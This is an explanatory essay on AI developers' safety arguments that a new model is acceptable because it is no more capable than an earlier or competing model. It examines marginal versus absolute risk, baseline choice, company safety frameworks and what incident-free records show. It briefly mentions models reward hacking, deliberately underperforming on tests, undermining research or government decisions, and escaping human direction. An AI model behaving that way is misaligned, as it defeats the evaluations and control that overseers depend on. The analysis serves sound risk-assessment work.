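# Arguing that a new AI model is safe because it is no more capable than one already released

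## What the argument claims and what it assumes

Companies that develop large AI models often publish their reasons for thinking that a new model will not help anyone cause a disaster. One common reason they give is that the new model can do no more harm than an existing one, which may be their own or a competitor's. Some developers conclude from this that the new model is safe, while others conclude only that releasing it makes little difference.

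Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 contains a clear example of this argument. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Before releasing Opus 4.8 in May 2026, Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, tested it for abilities relevant to chemical and biological weapons and to the automation of AI research. It also tested for signs of misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals that the developers did not intend. It concluded that the model "does not advance the capability frontier" beyond Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, and that catastrophic risks from deployment "remain low given our current mitigations". Anthropic reasoned the same way about particular risks. For instance, it judged that Opus 4.8's ability to automate research fell between that of its direct predecessor, Opus 4.7, and that of Mythos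 Preview, and it left its existing risk assessment unchanged.

Anthropic ran the tests first here, then used the comparison to interpret the results. Under its safety policy, the company periodically publishes Risk Reports that assess the overall level of risk from its models. A new model needs a further published analysis only if it is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks Anthropic has already analysed publicly. That condition mattered a month later, when Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5 as a model that "advances our capability frontier", so comparing it with an earlier Claude could not show that it was safe. The company released the model to the general public, under the name Claude Fable 5, only with extra safeguards that block work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

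### Safety cases, inability and two kinds of risk

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nuclear operators and aircraft makers have long written them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommends them for the most capable AI models, with reviewers presuming that a system is unsafe until the developer's argument shows otherwise.

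The natural safety case for a model of modest ability is an inability argument, which holds that the model lacks the capability to cause the harm in question. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual steps. A red team, whose members play the part of attackers, lists the ways someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe. It then designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the attacks either. The developer shows that the model fails these tasks even after fine-tuning, which is further training aimed at the tasks. The argument assumes that fine-tuning brings out what the model can do, that the model will stay incapable for as long as it is in use, and that the red team is about as inventive as real attackers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* describes the inability argument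 as the one people implicitly make whenever they cite capability tests to show that a system is safe.

More capable models need other arguments. Clymer and colleagues list control (measures around the model prevent the harm), trustworthiness (the model could cause the harm but reliably does not) and deference (credible AI advisers judge the model safe).

Absolute risk is the total risk a model poses. Marginal risk is the risk it adds relative to a stated baseline, such as a world in which people have web search and the models already on the market. A model can have a high absolute risk and a marginal risk near zero.

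### The predecessor argument

Call the older model in the comparison the reference model. Anthropic's reasoning about Opus 4.8 is then an instance of what can be called the predecessor argument:

1. The risk from the reference model is acceptable.
2. The new model is no more capable than the reference model in the respects that matter for that risk.
3. Nothing else that affects the risk differs between the two.
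4. Therefore the risk from the new model is acceptable.

Let R(c, x) be the risk from a model with capabilities c in circumstances x, where x includes the safeguards, the users, the model's own tendencies and the state of the world's defences. Let T be the highest acceptable risk. The premises are that R(c_ref, x) ≤ T, that c_new ≤ c_ref, and that x is the same for both models. The conclusion that R(c_new, x) ≤ T also depends on the assumption, which developers seldom state, that less capability never means more risk. This is plausible for weapons, where the attacker's lack of skill is the main obstacle, but less so for accidents. Buhl and colleagues point out that some risks, such as system failure in high-stakes settings, have little to do with dangerous capabilities. A weaker model that makes more mistakes in a hospital could easily be more dangerous than a stronger one.

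Another difficulty is that the single symbol c stands for many abilities, and a model can be weaker overall but stronger at one of them. The LessWrong post *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic's comparison holds only if Opus 4.8 is at most as capable as Mythos Preview on every relevant axis. It reports that Opus 4.8 scored higher on two chemical and biological evaluations, one on evading the screening of synthesis orders and one on predicting the behaviour of RNA sequences. According to the post, Anthropic discounted both results. The post goes too far in calling this a decision not to test, since both results come from Anthropic's own tests. Two higher scores also do not establish that Opus 4.8 would be the better tool for making a weapon. But they do mean that "does not advance the capability frontier" was a judgement based on mixed results, and a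 reviewer could reasonably want to see it defended.

The premise that nothing else differs was false in this case, because Opus 4.8 was going on general release, whereas Mythos Preview, the more capable model, was not generally available. Anthropic therefore added two routes to harm to its misalignment analysis: the model might undermine research at other well-resourced AI developers, or decisions within major governments. It assessed these separately rather than relying on the comparison with Mythos Preview.

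The same premise covers safeguards. If a developer cleared the reference model because it was incapable of harm, that clearance extends fairly directly to a new model with no greater capability. If the developer cleared it because filters and monitoring kept a capable model in check, the new model also needs protection at least as good. Anthropic's phrase "given our current mitigations" puts Opus 4.8 at least partly in the second case. Anthropic made this dependence on safeguards explicit for a later model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which it deployed with the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Claude Opus 5.

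The remaining premise is that the reference model's risk was acceptable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes the model as the company's most capable to date, with a "striking leap" in many test scores, so nobody could have shown it was safe by comparing it with a weaker predecessor. In general, a chain of comparisons has to end at a model that somebody assessed directly.

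The argument also assumes that the standard stays the same. Between the two releases, Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The old wording concerned significant help to threat actors in causing damage far beyond that of past catastrophes, and the new wording concerns a model that can stand in for scarce human experts. Anthropic calls the change a clarification. The LessWrong post calls it a higher threshold and objects that a model below the new threshold might still reach the old one. The predecessor argument can be used to answer that objection, because if Mythos Preview fell short of the old threshold and Opus 4.8 is no more capable, then Opus 4.8 falls short of it too. But this answer depends on the premise that Opus 4.8 is no more capable, which the two biological results put in doubt.

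### The availability argument

A developer can use much the same comparison for a different purpose. What can be called the availability argument runs as follows:

1. The people who would misuse the new model can already get the reference model, and nobody can withdraw it.
2. The new model is no more capable than the reference model in the respects that matter for misuse.
3. Without the new model, those people would have used the reference model anyway.
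4. Therefore releasing the new model adds little risk.

The argument usually concerns an open-weight release, in which a developer publishes a model's trained parameters for anyone to download, modify and run. Anthropic could not have made this argument about Opus 4.8, because the public had no general access to Mythos Preview and the company could have shut that model off.

The argument does not require the reference model to be safe. Suppose that criminals use a freely downloadable model to carry out ten serious attacks a year. Another developer releases an equally capable model, half the criminals switch to it, and the total stays at ten. The marginal risk of the new release is zero, because the total is the same with or without it. The marginal risk would also be zero if the total had stayed at a thousand a year, or at none, so the conclusion doesn't show whether the total is tolerable.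 Nor does it show that the new model is harmless in use, since criminals in the example now use it for five attacks a year.

If comparable models are already available and the new model is no more capable than they are, these premises support the conclusion that the new model adds little risk. To conclude that it is safe, as the predecessor argument does, the developer would also have to show that the risk from the comparable models is acceptable, and their availability does not show that. Confusing the two conclusions is a common and easy mistake, because both arguments make the same claim about capability and "low marginal risk" sounds like "low risk".

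Conversely, a model that poses an acceptable risk may still add to the existing risk, as when a developer gives the general public a capability that only selected customers had before. Small additions can also accumulate. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts comparison with available models as a way to measure marginal risk, but warns that total risk could keep growing if existing models are the only baseline.

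### Why developers compare

Developers do not estimate the absolute risk instead, mainly because nobody knows how to do it well. Buhl and colleagues give an illustrative limit of the kind used in other industries, a chance below one in ten million per year of causing an event that kills a thousand people or more. Testing cannot measure a frequency that low, so a developer would have to estimate it from guesses about who might attack, how, and how much the model would help them. Buhl and colleagues therefore expect early safety cases to rely on broad qualitative goals or on proxies such as capability thresholds.

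The AI Security Institute advises that confidence in an inability argument should fall as test results approach the threshold, because it becomes less certain that the tests capture the model's real capability, that the threshold is in the right place, and that the model is not deliberately underperforming. Comparing the model with one already released removes the doubt about the threshold, since the developer only needs to know which model is more capable and not the level at which capability becomes dangerous, but the other two doubts remain.

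The other reason to rely on comparison is that it saves work. Developers update their models every few months, and a full assessment takes expert time, outside testers and sometimes trials with human participants. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1 describes the policy then in force, which required a comprehensive assessment only if a new model was "notably more capable" than the last model to undergo one. A model met this standard if it either showed a gain on automated tests, in areas relevant to risk, equivalent to at least four times the effective compute (a measure that counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power), or had accumulated six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements. The first condition therefore treated any gain below the fourfold threshold as no increase in capability. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.1 met neither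 condition relative to Claude Opus 4, so its rules did not require a new comprehensive assessment.

Anthropic still ran some tests voluntarily, in a reduced form. It used an abridged, English-only set of safeguard evaluations. Its alignment study was a "lightweight" follow-up because, given how it had built Opus 4.1, it expected the model to behave similarly to Opus 4. The results mostly matched that expectation. But Anthropic also saw slight regressions on some tests of reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored instead of solving it, and thought Opus 4.1 might do this somewhat more often than Opus 4 in real use. The difference is minor, but a comparison of capabilities alone would have missed it.

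### Comparison in the safety-case literature

Safety engineers argued by comparison long before AI developers did. Buhl and colleagues divide safety arguments into direct estimates of risk, comparisons with other systems, and adherence to guidelines. They took this division from European rail rules, which give operators three ways to show that a risk is acceptable.

The most detailed classification for AI is in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 112 studies led from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. It separates what a developer claims from how the developer argues for it. An absolute safety claim is that a system is acceptably safe for a purpose, while a marginal safety claim is that it is at least as safe as a comparator. A "comparative" argument shows that a system does no worse than a baseline on defined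 measures. The confusingly named "comparison-based" argument infers that a system is safe because it is similar to another system that is safe. The predecessor argument is comparison-based and concludes with an absolute claim, while the availability argument is closer to the comparative kind and concludes with a marginal claim.

Lee and colleagues' definition of marginal risk fits the release of a new model imperfectly. They define marginal risk as the risk of the new arrangement minus the risk of the old one, and their worked case is a government tender process in which an AI model replaces one of two human reviewers. The subtraction makes sense there because the new arrangement replaces the old. But a newly released model usually joins the existing ones, so whether it adds risk depends on what its users would otherwise have done, which the definition leaves out.

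Even careful authors sometimes confuse marginal claims with absolute ones. Lee and colleagues illustrate reasoning from test results with a new language model that equals or beats widely used ones such as ChatGPT and Gemini on safety benchmarks and is "therefore" considered safe and acceptable. The example doesn't establish that ChatGPT or Gemini is safe. In the tender case, they report average inconsistency of 3.0% between two human reviewers and 2.8% between a human and the AI, over 200 synthetic tenders, which gives a marginal risk of −0.2 percentage points. Yet they check the absolute rate of 2.8% against their 5% limit on the difference, instead of the marginal figure. Both figures are within the limit, so the mistake doesn't change the result.

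Their survey suggests that the problem is widespread. They found that comparative and marginal claims often rest on a "no worse than" baseline without stating how large a shortfall would be tolerable or whether anyone had established that the comparator was safe. They recommend that every such safety case name its comparator and its thresholds.

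## Choosing the reference model

A developer's choice of reference model can affect the result of a comparison more than anything in the tests. Suppose a developer gives novices a set of tasks that someone would have to master to make a biological weapon. They complete 5% of the tasks with the tools of 2023, 20% with the best open-weight model, 30% with the best closed model (one that people can use only through its developer's service), and 32% with the new model. The developer can truthfully report that the new model raises success by 27, 12 or 2 percentage points, depending on which of the other three it chooses as the reference.

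These figures measure different effects. The 27 points are how much AI progress since 2023, including this release, has helped a novice. The 12 points are what the new model adds for someone who would otherwise have used the open-weight model, and the 2 points are what it adds for someone who can already use the best closed model without restriction. Perhaps few attackers have such access. If the closed model's filters block most questions about weapons, an attacker's real alternative is the open-weight model. Releasing the new model without comparable filters then adds 12 points for that attacker, even though the two best models are only 2 points apart.

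*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. In the example, going from 5% to 32% is a more than sixfold increase and going from 30% to 32% is an increase of one-fifteenth, but neither ratio measures how many more people would die. Two extra percentage points could matter a great deal if they include the one step that used to stop people.

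### What each candidate can support

The developer's own previous model is the easiest reference to study, because the developer has its trained parameters, its old test results and some record of how people have used it. The developer can also run both models through the same tests with the filters off. The previous model suits the predecessor argument, provided that somebody has assessed it directly.

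OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) includes a standing rule for comparing a new model with an earlier one. The framework governs how the company decides whether a model needs special safeguards. Its main threshold is "High" capability, meaning capability that significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. If OpenAI fine-tunes or compresses a model it has already found to be below High, the new model ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe its capability has increased significantly. The rule requires an assessed reference model, but it doesn't define how large an increase counts as significant.

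But a developer's own model is a poor reference for the availability argument. The developer can usually withdraw a closed model or tighten its filters, so it does not have to accept the risk from that model as fixed. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that it is unclear whether the baseline should include a company's own systems or only those of its competitors. If a company may count its own, it can use a dangerous model it has already released to justify releasing another.

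The best open-weight model suits the availability argument much better, since anyone can download it and nobody can recall it. It is also fairly easy to study, because any developer can run it next to the new model, fine-tune it and remove its refusals. The quality of its safeguards hardly matters, because users who run it on their own machines can remove them. Developers can't be sure how much more capability people will draw out of it later. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since techniques for drawing out capability keep improving. Underestimating the reference model is at least a cautious error, because it makes the new model seem to add more capability than it does.

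A competitor's closed model is often closer to the frontier, so comparing with it tends to give the smallest increase in capability. It is also the hardest reference to study. OpenAI tests its own models in a version that almost never refuses, but it ordinarily can't get such a version of another company's model. The competitor may also have found its model acceptable only because of safeguards that the new model lacks, which undermines the predecessor argument. The availability argument is weak too, because the competitor could shut its model off soon after the comparison.

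*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) nevertheless recommends comparing open-weight releases with proprietary models as well as with existing tools. It argues that a model adds little risk if it only replicates capabilities that are "already cheap and accessible elsewhere". This reasoning is sound for capabilities that people can use through a proprietary model. However, those capabilities may fall well short of what the model does in its developer's own tests, and the published test scores are the evidence an outsider is most likely to have.

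The remaining candidate is a fixed baseline from before modern AI, which does not depend on what other developers release. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one way to estimate it. The analyst breaks a scenario such as a cyberattack into parameters and estimates each one for an attacker who has no language model, using historical frequencies, incident reports and case studies. Experts in the field then review the estimates. The marginal risk is the amount by which the scenario's risk rises when language models are added. The method works less well for loss of control, where an AI system escapes human direction. A world without AI has no such events, so there is no starting rate to estimate and the marginal risk is the whole risk.

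Experiments with a fixed baseline probably get harder to run as time passes. Volunteers in the comparison group have learnt to work with AI, search engines return text that AI wrote, and some closed models from 2023 may no longer be available to test. But a small increase over a fixed baseline supports a stronger conclusion than a small increase over a recent model, namely that the world with the new model is, in this respect, not much more dangerous than the world of 2023. If the risk in 2023 was tolerable, that is close to a claim about absolute risk. A large increase is harder to interpret, because the new release may have contributed little of it. In the example, novices could already get 15 of the 27 points from a model that anyone can download.

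### Fixed and moving baselines

A developer also has to choose between a fixed baseline, which stays the same for later models, and a moving baseline, which adds each new model as it is released. Alaga and Chen (2025) make nearly the same distinction in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. Their "pre-AI" baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023, and their "post-AI" baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. They reviewed AI developers' safety policies and found that the developers were inconsistent in specifying which baseline they use.

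Calling a 2023 baseline "pre-AI" is imprecise, because capable chatbots were already on the market that year. A developer who uses this baseline still has to say whether the comparison group may use those chatbots. In the example, novices might complete 5% of the tasks with a search engine and noticeably more with the best chatbot of 2023, and "2023-level technology" could describe either tool.

Alaga and Chen worry that, with post-AI baselines, each model can look incrementally safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. They recommend that developers state which kind of baseline they use, be more open about the factors that drive risk, and prepare to reduce the aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. Stating the baseline takes almost no effort. The developer in the example could print 27, 12 and 2 side by side, and readers could pick the figure that fits their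 question. Reducing the aggregate risk is far harder, since no single developer controls it. Even the easy recommendation seems to have had little effect so far. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), published about a year after Alaga and Chen's paper, still describes developers' use of marginal risk as widespread and inconsistent.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, discusses the choice in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). It says that what it calls static historical standards are consistent and give a clear benchmark. But it also says that they could handicap a developer whose competitors proceed with weaker safeguards, and that developers may be unable to keep to them without industry-wide or international standards. It adds that static standards ignore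 changes in the threats in the world, which sometimes have causes unrelated to AI.

According to the Forum, a marginal assessment does respond to such changes, but it carries two dangers. One is "risk creep", in which many small increases in risk add up. The other is that an irresponsible company can shift the baseline for everybody else by releasing a risky model. The Forum does not choose between the approaches. It suggests that developers might commit to safety standards at least as strict as the industry's current ones, and share enough information about their safeguards for others to do the same.

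The objection that a static standard would handicap companies concerns who bears the burden of safety, and it comes from the companies that would bear it. It doesn't affect whether a model is dangerous. The objection that the world changes is stronger, but answering it doesn't require a baseline that includes competitors' models. Anthropic's original 2023 policy let the baseline shift if defences improved or dangerous information became easier to find, but expressly excluded the effect of other companies' language models. Such a baseline can follow changes in medicine or computer security without letting a company justify its release by pointing to another company's.

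### What company frameworks allow

Later frameworks moved away from that exclusion. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues at the nonprofit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examined the safety frameworks that thirteen organisations had published by October 2025. It found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) refer, explicitly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models. A competitor's model can affect both whether a company judges its new model dangerous at all and how strong it decides the safeguards must be.

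Microsoft, Amazon and Meta compare a new model with other models when they judge how dangerous it is. Under its February 2025 framework, Microsoft considers the "marginal capability uplift" that a model provides over available tools, including current open-weight models. In the example, that uplift would be 12 points. Under its framework from the same month, Amazon looks for material uplift beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". Amazon's figure could be 27 points or much less, depending on whether a chatbot counts as an existing tool.

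Meta's test, also from February 2025, is the hardest to meet for anyone trying to show that a model is dangerous. A model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, two equally capable models could each stay below the threshold because the scenario could occur with the other. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice. They also describe a legal problem with the same structure. A worker has worked in five asbestos mines, and exposure in any two of them is enough to cause the disease, so each mine's owner can say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable. Williams and colleagues suggest that AI companies could face a similar claim, particularly if they recognised a risk and then weakened their protections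 because a competitor had none.

OpenAI brings in competitors when it sets its safeguards. Its framework provides for the case in which another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards (Critical capability is the more serious level, at which a model creates a new kind of route to severe harm). If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust its own safeguards in that area, on three conditions:

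- It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to validate that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, and it does stop OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but it sets no minimum level of safeguards. If a competitor has none, almost any safeguard is more protective. Preventing harm therefore depends mostly on the condition on overall risk, which is the hardest of the three to check.

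A less-noticed passage in the same framework describes how OpenAI's internal safety group decides whether the safeguards for any model above a threshold are sufficient. One of the things the group considers is the "baseline risk from other deployments", which it assesses by reviewing other companies' models and any public evidence of their safeguards. Because this is part of the ordinary decision, competitors can influence it without OpenAI invoking the special clause or announcing that it has lowered its requirements. The standard of evidence is also much lower, since the group can rely on "any public evidence" rather than rigorous confirmation.

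These clauses may change. Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after a forthcoming model, Astra, came close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

Google DeepMind changed which models it accepts as a reference. An earlier provision, quoted by the Frontier Model Forum in June 2025, let Google adjust its security levels if a model was not meaningfully different from widely available models "that have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". This did not require evidence that the reference models were safe, as the predecessor argument does, but it excluded models known to have caused or contributed to severe risks. The September 2025 version, quoted by Williams and colleagues, drops that condition and allows comparison with any publicly available models "that have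 weaker security", which is the availability argument.

The availability argument is fairly strong for security, which here means protecting a model's parameters from theft, because nobody needs to steal parameters they can download. According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also appears to permit comparisons with open models for security, but whether it permits them for safety is less clear. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) interprets Google's September version more broadly, as allowing the company to justify deployment decisions by comparison with competitors, and marks it down for that. The security clause alone does not support that broad reading. But Google also wrote that certain mitigations protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection, and that remark could be used to justify weakening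 safeguards other than security.

Anthropic has changed its position the most. Its May 2025 policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed one of its capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent measures. In return, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to press the US government to regulate. Because the competitor only had to be about to pass a threshold, the policy allowed a comparison with a model that did not yet exist. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* had warned against such comparisons a year earlier, saying that each company might behave recklessly because it expects its competitors to.

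Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from a stricter set of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit on its own to the stricter set, although it expects to meet parts of it anyway. It has also committed to follow the recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too. Under the old clause, by contrast, a careless competitor could release Anthropic from a standard that otherwise applied.

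Anthropic says its earlier policy committed it to reducing absolute risk to acceptable levels "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". This overstates the difference between the two policies, because the earlier one had a clause on competitors that made the commitment conditional.

Anthropic still judges how dangerous a model is against a fixed baseline, at least in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. That threshold concerns a model that can replace experts whom a team would otherwise have to recruit, and a footnote defines "otherwise" as having access only to the best AI models of 2023. However capable a competitor's later model is, it therefore can't bring a new Claude model below the threshold, and can only affect what Anthropic does about a model that has crossed it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the company's Risk Reports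 are to assess both overall and marginal risk, so readers should be able to see when the two differ.

### The companies' reasons

Under its old clause, Anthropic reasoned that if a competitor had already passed a threshold without protection, Anthropic's own model would add little to the risk. OpenAI similarly says that a competitor's unprotected model limits how far OpenAI's safeguards can reduce the risk. Both are forms of the availability argument. Williams and colleagues find the idea intuitively reasonable, and suggest a further motive that none of the frameworks mentions. Safeguards take money and time, so a company that maintains them alone may fall behind its competitors.

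The LessWrong post *Marginal Risk is BS* objects that, with only three to ten frontier developers, each one's marginal risk should be at least roughly a tenth of the total. This assumes the risk divides evenly among them, as it might if each company's model had a separate chance of causing a disaster. But if one unprotected model already gives attackers everything they need, a second may add almost nothing. The objection is therefore more persuasive for loss of control than for misuse.

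Anthropic's newer argument is that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen. This differs from the availability argument, which holds that strict safeguards on one model would make little difference. Anthropic claims that stopping to build them could make the world less safe, and a comparison of capabilities is no evidence for that. To support the claim, Anthropic would have to show that staying at the frontier reduces risk by more than its models add.

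Other industries also compare new systems with existing ones, but they rarely choose the reference in this way. Williams and colleagues cite a principle from European transport regulation (GAMAB, from its French initials) that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. Their closest parallel is biosecurity research, where one more laboratory working with a virus may add little risk if several already work with it. However, those laboratories are strictly regulated, unlike AI developers.

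### Whether a developer can check a competitor's model

A company with a good reason to compare its model with a competitor's may still be unable to do so properly. Williams and colleagues break the comparison into steps and find difficulties in each.

The company first has to establish that the competitor's model has passed a dangerous threshold. Developers struggle to do this even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections while still unsure whether the model required them, and explained that such evaluations are "inherently challenging". An outsider has less evidence. A competitor's published results may be incomplete, may come from tests that nobody else runs in the same way, or may exaggerate what the model can do, since companies like to advertise capable models. Suppose the best closed model in the example enables novices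 to complete 22% of the tasks, but its developer's publicity implies 30%. Anyone who relies on the publicity will report that the new model adds 2 points when it actually adds 10.

The company must then show that the competitor's safeguards are weaker. Competitors keep some measures confidential, and conversations with a model do not reveal everything its developer does to control misuse. Two companies may also achieve equivalent protection with quite different methods. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies have rigorous ways to judge how well their own safeguards work, so companies are unlikely to be able to judge a competitor's.

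Finally, the company has to show that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. To do this, it has to define "meaningfully" and rely on assumptions about how attackers choose and combine models, which may not hold in practice. Williams and colleagues found that the frameworks do not explain how companies carry out any of these steps.

Several of the likely mistakes favour the company that makes them. If a company overestimates the capability of a competitor's model or underestimates the competitor's safeguards, relaxing its own safeguards looks more acceptable. A company under commercial pressure has a motive to make both mistakes and to overestimate its own safeguards.

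A developer has much better evidence about an open-weight model, which it can download and test, than about a closed one. Cooperation between companies would narrow this gap. Williams and colleagues note that companies have occasionally worked together on evaluations, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. The information-sharing that the Frontier Model Forum proposes would help with the question of safeguards.

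## Showing that the reference model was safe

A premise of the predecessor argument is that the risk from the reference model was acceptable. A developer might clear model B because it is no more capable than model A, and then clear model C because it is no more capable than B. Neither comparison measures how dangerous A is. If the developer misjudged A, it may well have misjudged all three, and clearing a model D in the same way would repeat the mistake.

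Such a chain is a regress rather than a circle, because it has a beginning. It becomes circular if the reasoning returns to where it started, for instance if two competitors each justify their model by pointing to the other's. In both cases the argument fails unless somebody has assessed at least one of the models without comparing it with another.

Every comparison in a chain of cleared models adds a chance of error, even though a longer chain can look like more evidence. Suppose the original assessment of A had a 90% chance of being sound and each of the two later comparisons has a 95% chance, independently. The argument for C then has a 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 81%, chance of being sound. This doesn't make C 19% likely to be dangerous, since a model can be safe even if the argument for it is faulty. But the developer has weaker grounds for confidence in C than it had in A, although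 it may describe both in the same words.

### Assessment, experience and convention

A developer can argue that the first model in a chain is safe by citing a full risk assessment, a record of use in which no serious harm came to light, or merely the fact that people already accept the model.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out one version of a full assessment. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes the Code as a voluntary tool companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part for the most advanced models. Under it, a developer works out how its model could cause large-scale harm, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. The developer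 then decides whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a safety margin for what the tests may have missed. If it isn't, the developer adds safeguards and assesses the model again. The Code gives 20 working days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations.

The developer must also list the foreseeable conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold. Anyone who later uses the model as a reference needs this list to know which circumstances have to stay the same. The other two kinds of support do not include such a list. A full assessment can still be wrong if its tests are inadequate or its authors overlook something that could go wrong.

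A record of use covers whatever real users and attackers have tried, so it doesn't depend on anyone's imagination in that way. It shows that the model has not caused harm that was both frequent and easy to notice.

Acceptance by convention is weaker than either. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, a CSIRO framework for comparing an AI system with the process it would replace, discuss systems "deemed safe by convention". They observe that organisations usually accept an existing system because it has not caused a major failure or they have no better alternative, and rarely quantify its risks. In their example, which resembles Lee and colleagues' tender case, an AI system replaces one of two people who score applications. Chen and colleagues assume that the risk from the existing arrangement is tolerable, although nobody knows whether the human reviewers made good decisions in the past,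 and ask only whether the change would increase that risk.

The assumption is reasonable for the decision Chen and colleagues have in mind, because the organisation will go on assessing applications either way. They also give good reasons for not checking it. The right answer may be unknowable, may emerge only years later, as when an approved supplier turns out to be fraudulent, or may cost too much to establish. An organisation may also prefer not to collect the data. These reasons explain why nobody has measured the risk, but they aren't evidence that it is low. The convention is also much less established for an AI model than for human reviewers, since people may have used the model for only a year or two before its developer treats it as a standard.

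### What a clean record shows

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) describes a rule for interpreting surgical records in which a complication never appears. If none of n patients has suffered the complication, and n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. A surgeon who has performed 100 operations without the complication therefore can't rule out a 3% risk per operation.

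The same reasoning works for time. Suppose a model causes serious incidents independently and at a steady rate of λ a year. The chance of seeing none in t years is e^(−λt), which falls to 5% when λt is about 3, because −ln(0.05) ≈ 3.0. At 95% confidence, t years without a serious incident therefore rule out only rates above about 3/t a year. In the table, a model-year is one model in use for one year.

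| Record without an incident | Highest rate it leaves open, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 model-year | 3 a year |
| 2 model-years | 1.5 a year |
| 30 model-years | 1 in 10 years |
| 3,000 model-years | 1 in 1,000 years |

The first row means only that one clean year can't rule out three catastrophes a year, not that such a rate is likely. A clean year also does little to distinguish between more plausible rates. A model that causes a catastrophe once every ten years on average has a 90% chance of a clean first year, and one that causes a catastrophe once every thousand years has a 99.9% chance. Someone unsure which of these models they had should therefore raise the odds of the safer one by only about a tenth after a clean year.

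To bring the limit below 1 in 1,000 a year, a developer would need about 3,000 event-free model-years, such as 30 models in use for a century. It would also have to assume that all 30 models have the same rate and that this rate never changes. Buhl and colleagues give one in ten million a year as an illustrative limit, which would take 30 million event-free model-years.

Counting conversations instead of years doesn't help. Suppose people had 300 million conversations with a model in its first year and none led to a catastrophe. The limit is then 1 in 100 million per conversation. At that rate, another 300 million conversations would cause three catastrophes, which is the same limit as before. If use grew tenfold, the limit would be 30 a year.

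A clean record is much better evidence about common harms than about rare ones. If experts checked 30,000 uses of a model and found no serious error of a particular kind, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 uses produce one. For rare harms, a developer can also use tests. If the tests suggest that the model can't help with an attack, the true rate is probably far below the limit.

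The rule can mislead people who use it to compare two models. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, which proposes a different formula, warns that mixing methods may make comparisons incoherent. For example, a model with one incident in five years has an observed rate of 0.2 a year, while a model with none in one year has an upper limit of 3 a year. Comparing these two figures directly would make the model with the incident look safer.

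All of this assumes that people would have noticed an incident and traced it to the model, which is optimistic. Signatories to the Code have to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, and a death within ten. But these periods begin only when the developer learns that its model was involved, so they don't limit how long that discovery takes. According to the Code, information about the causes of an incident is also often scattered, and may be lost by the time a developer learns of it. In cases of deliberate misuse, the attacker has no reason to reveal which model they used.

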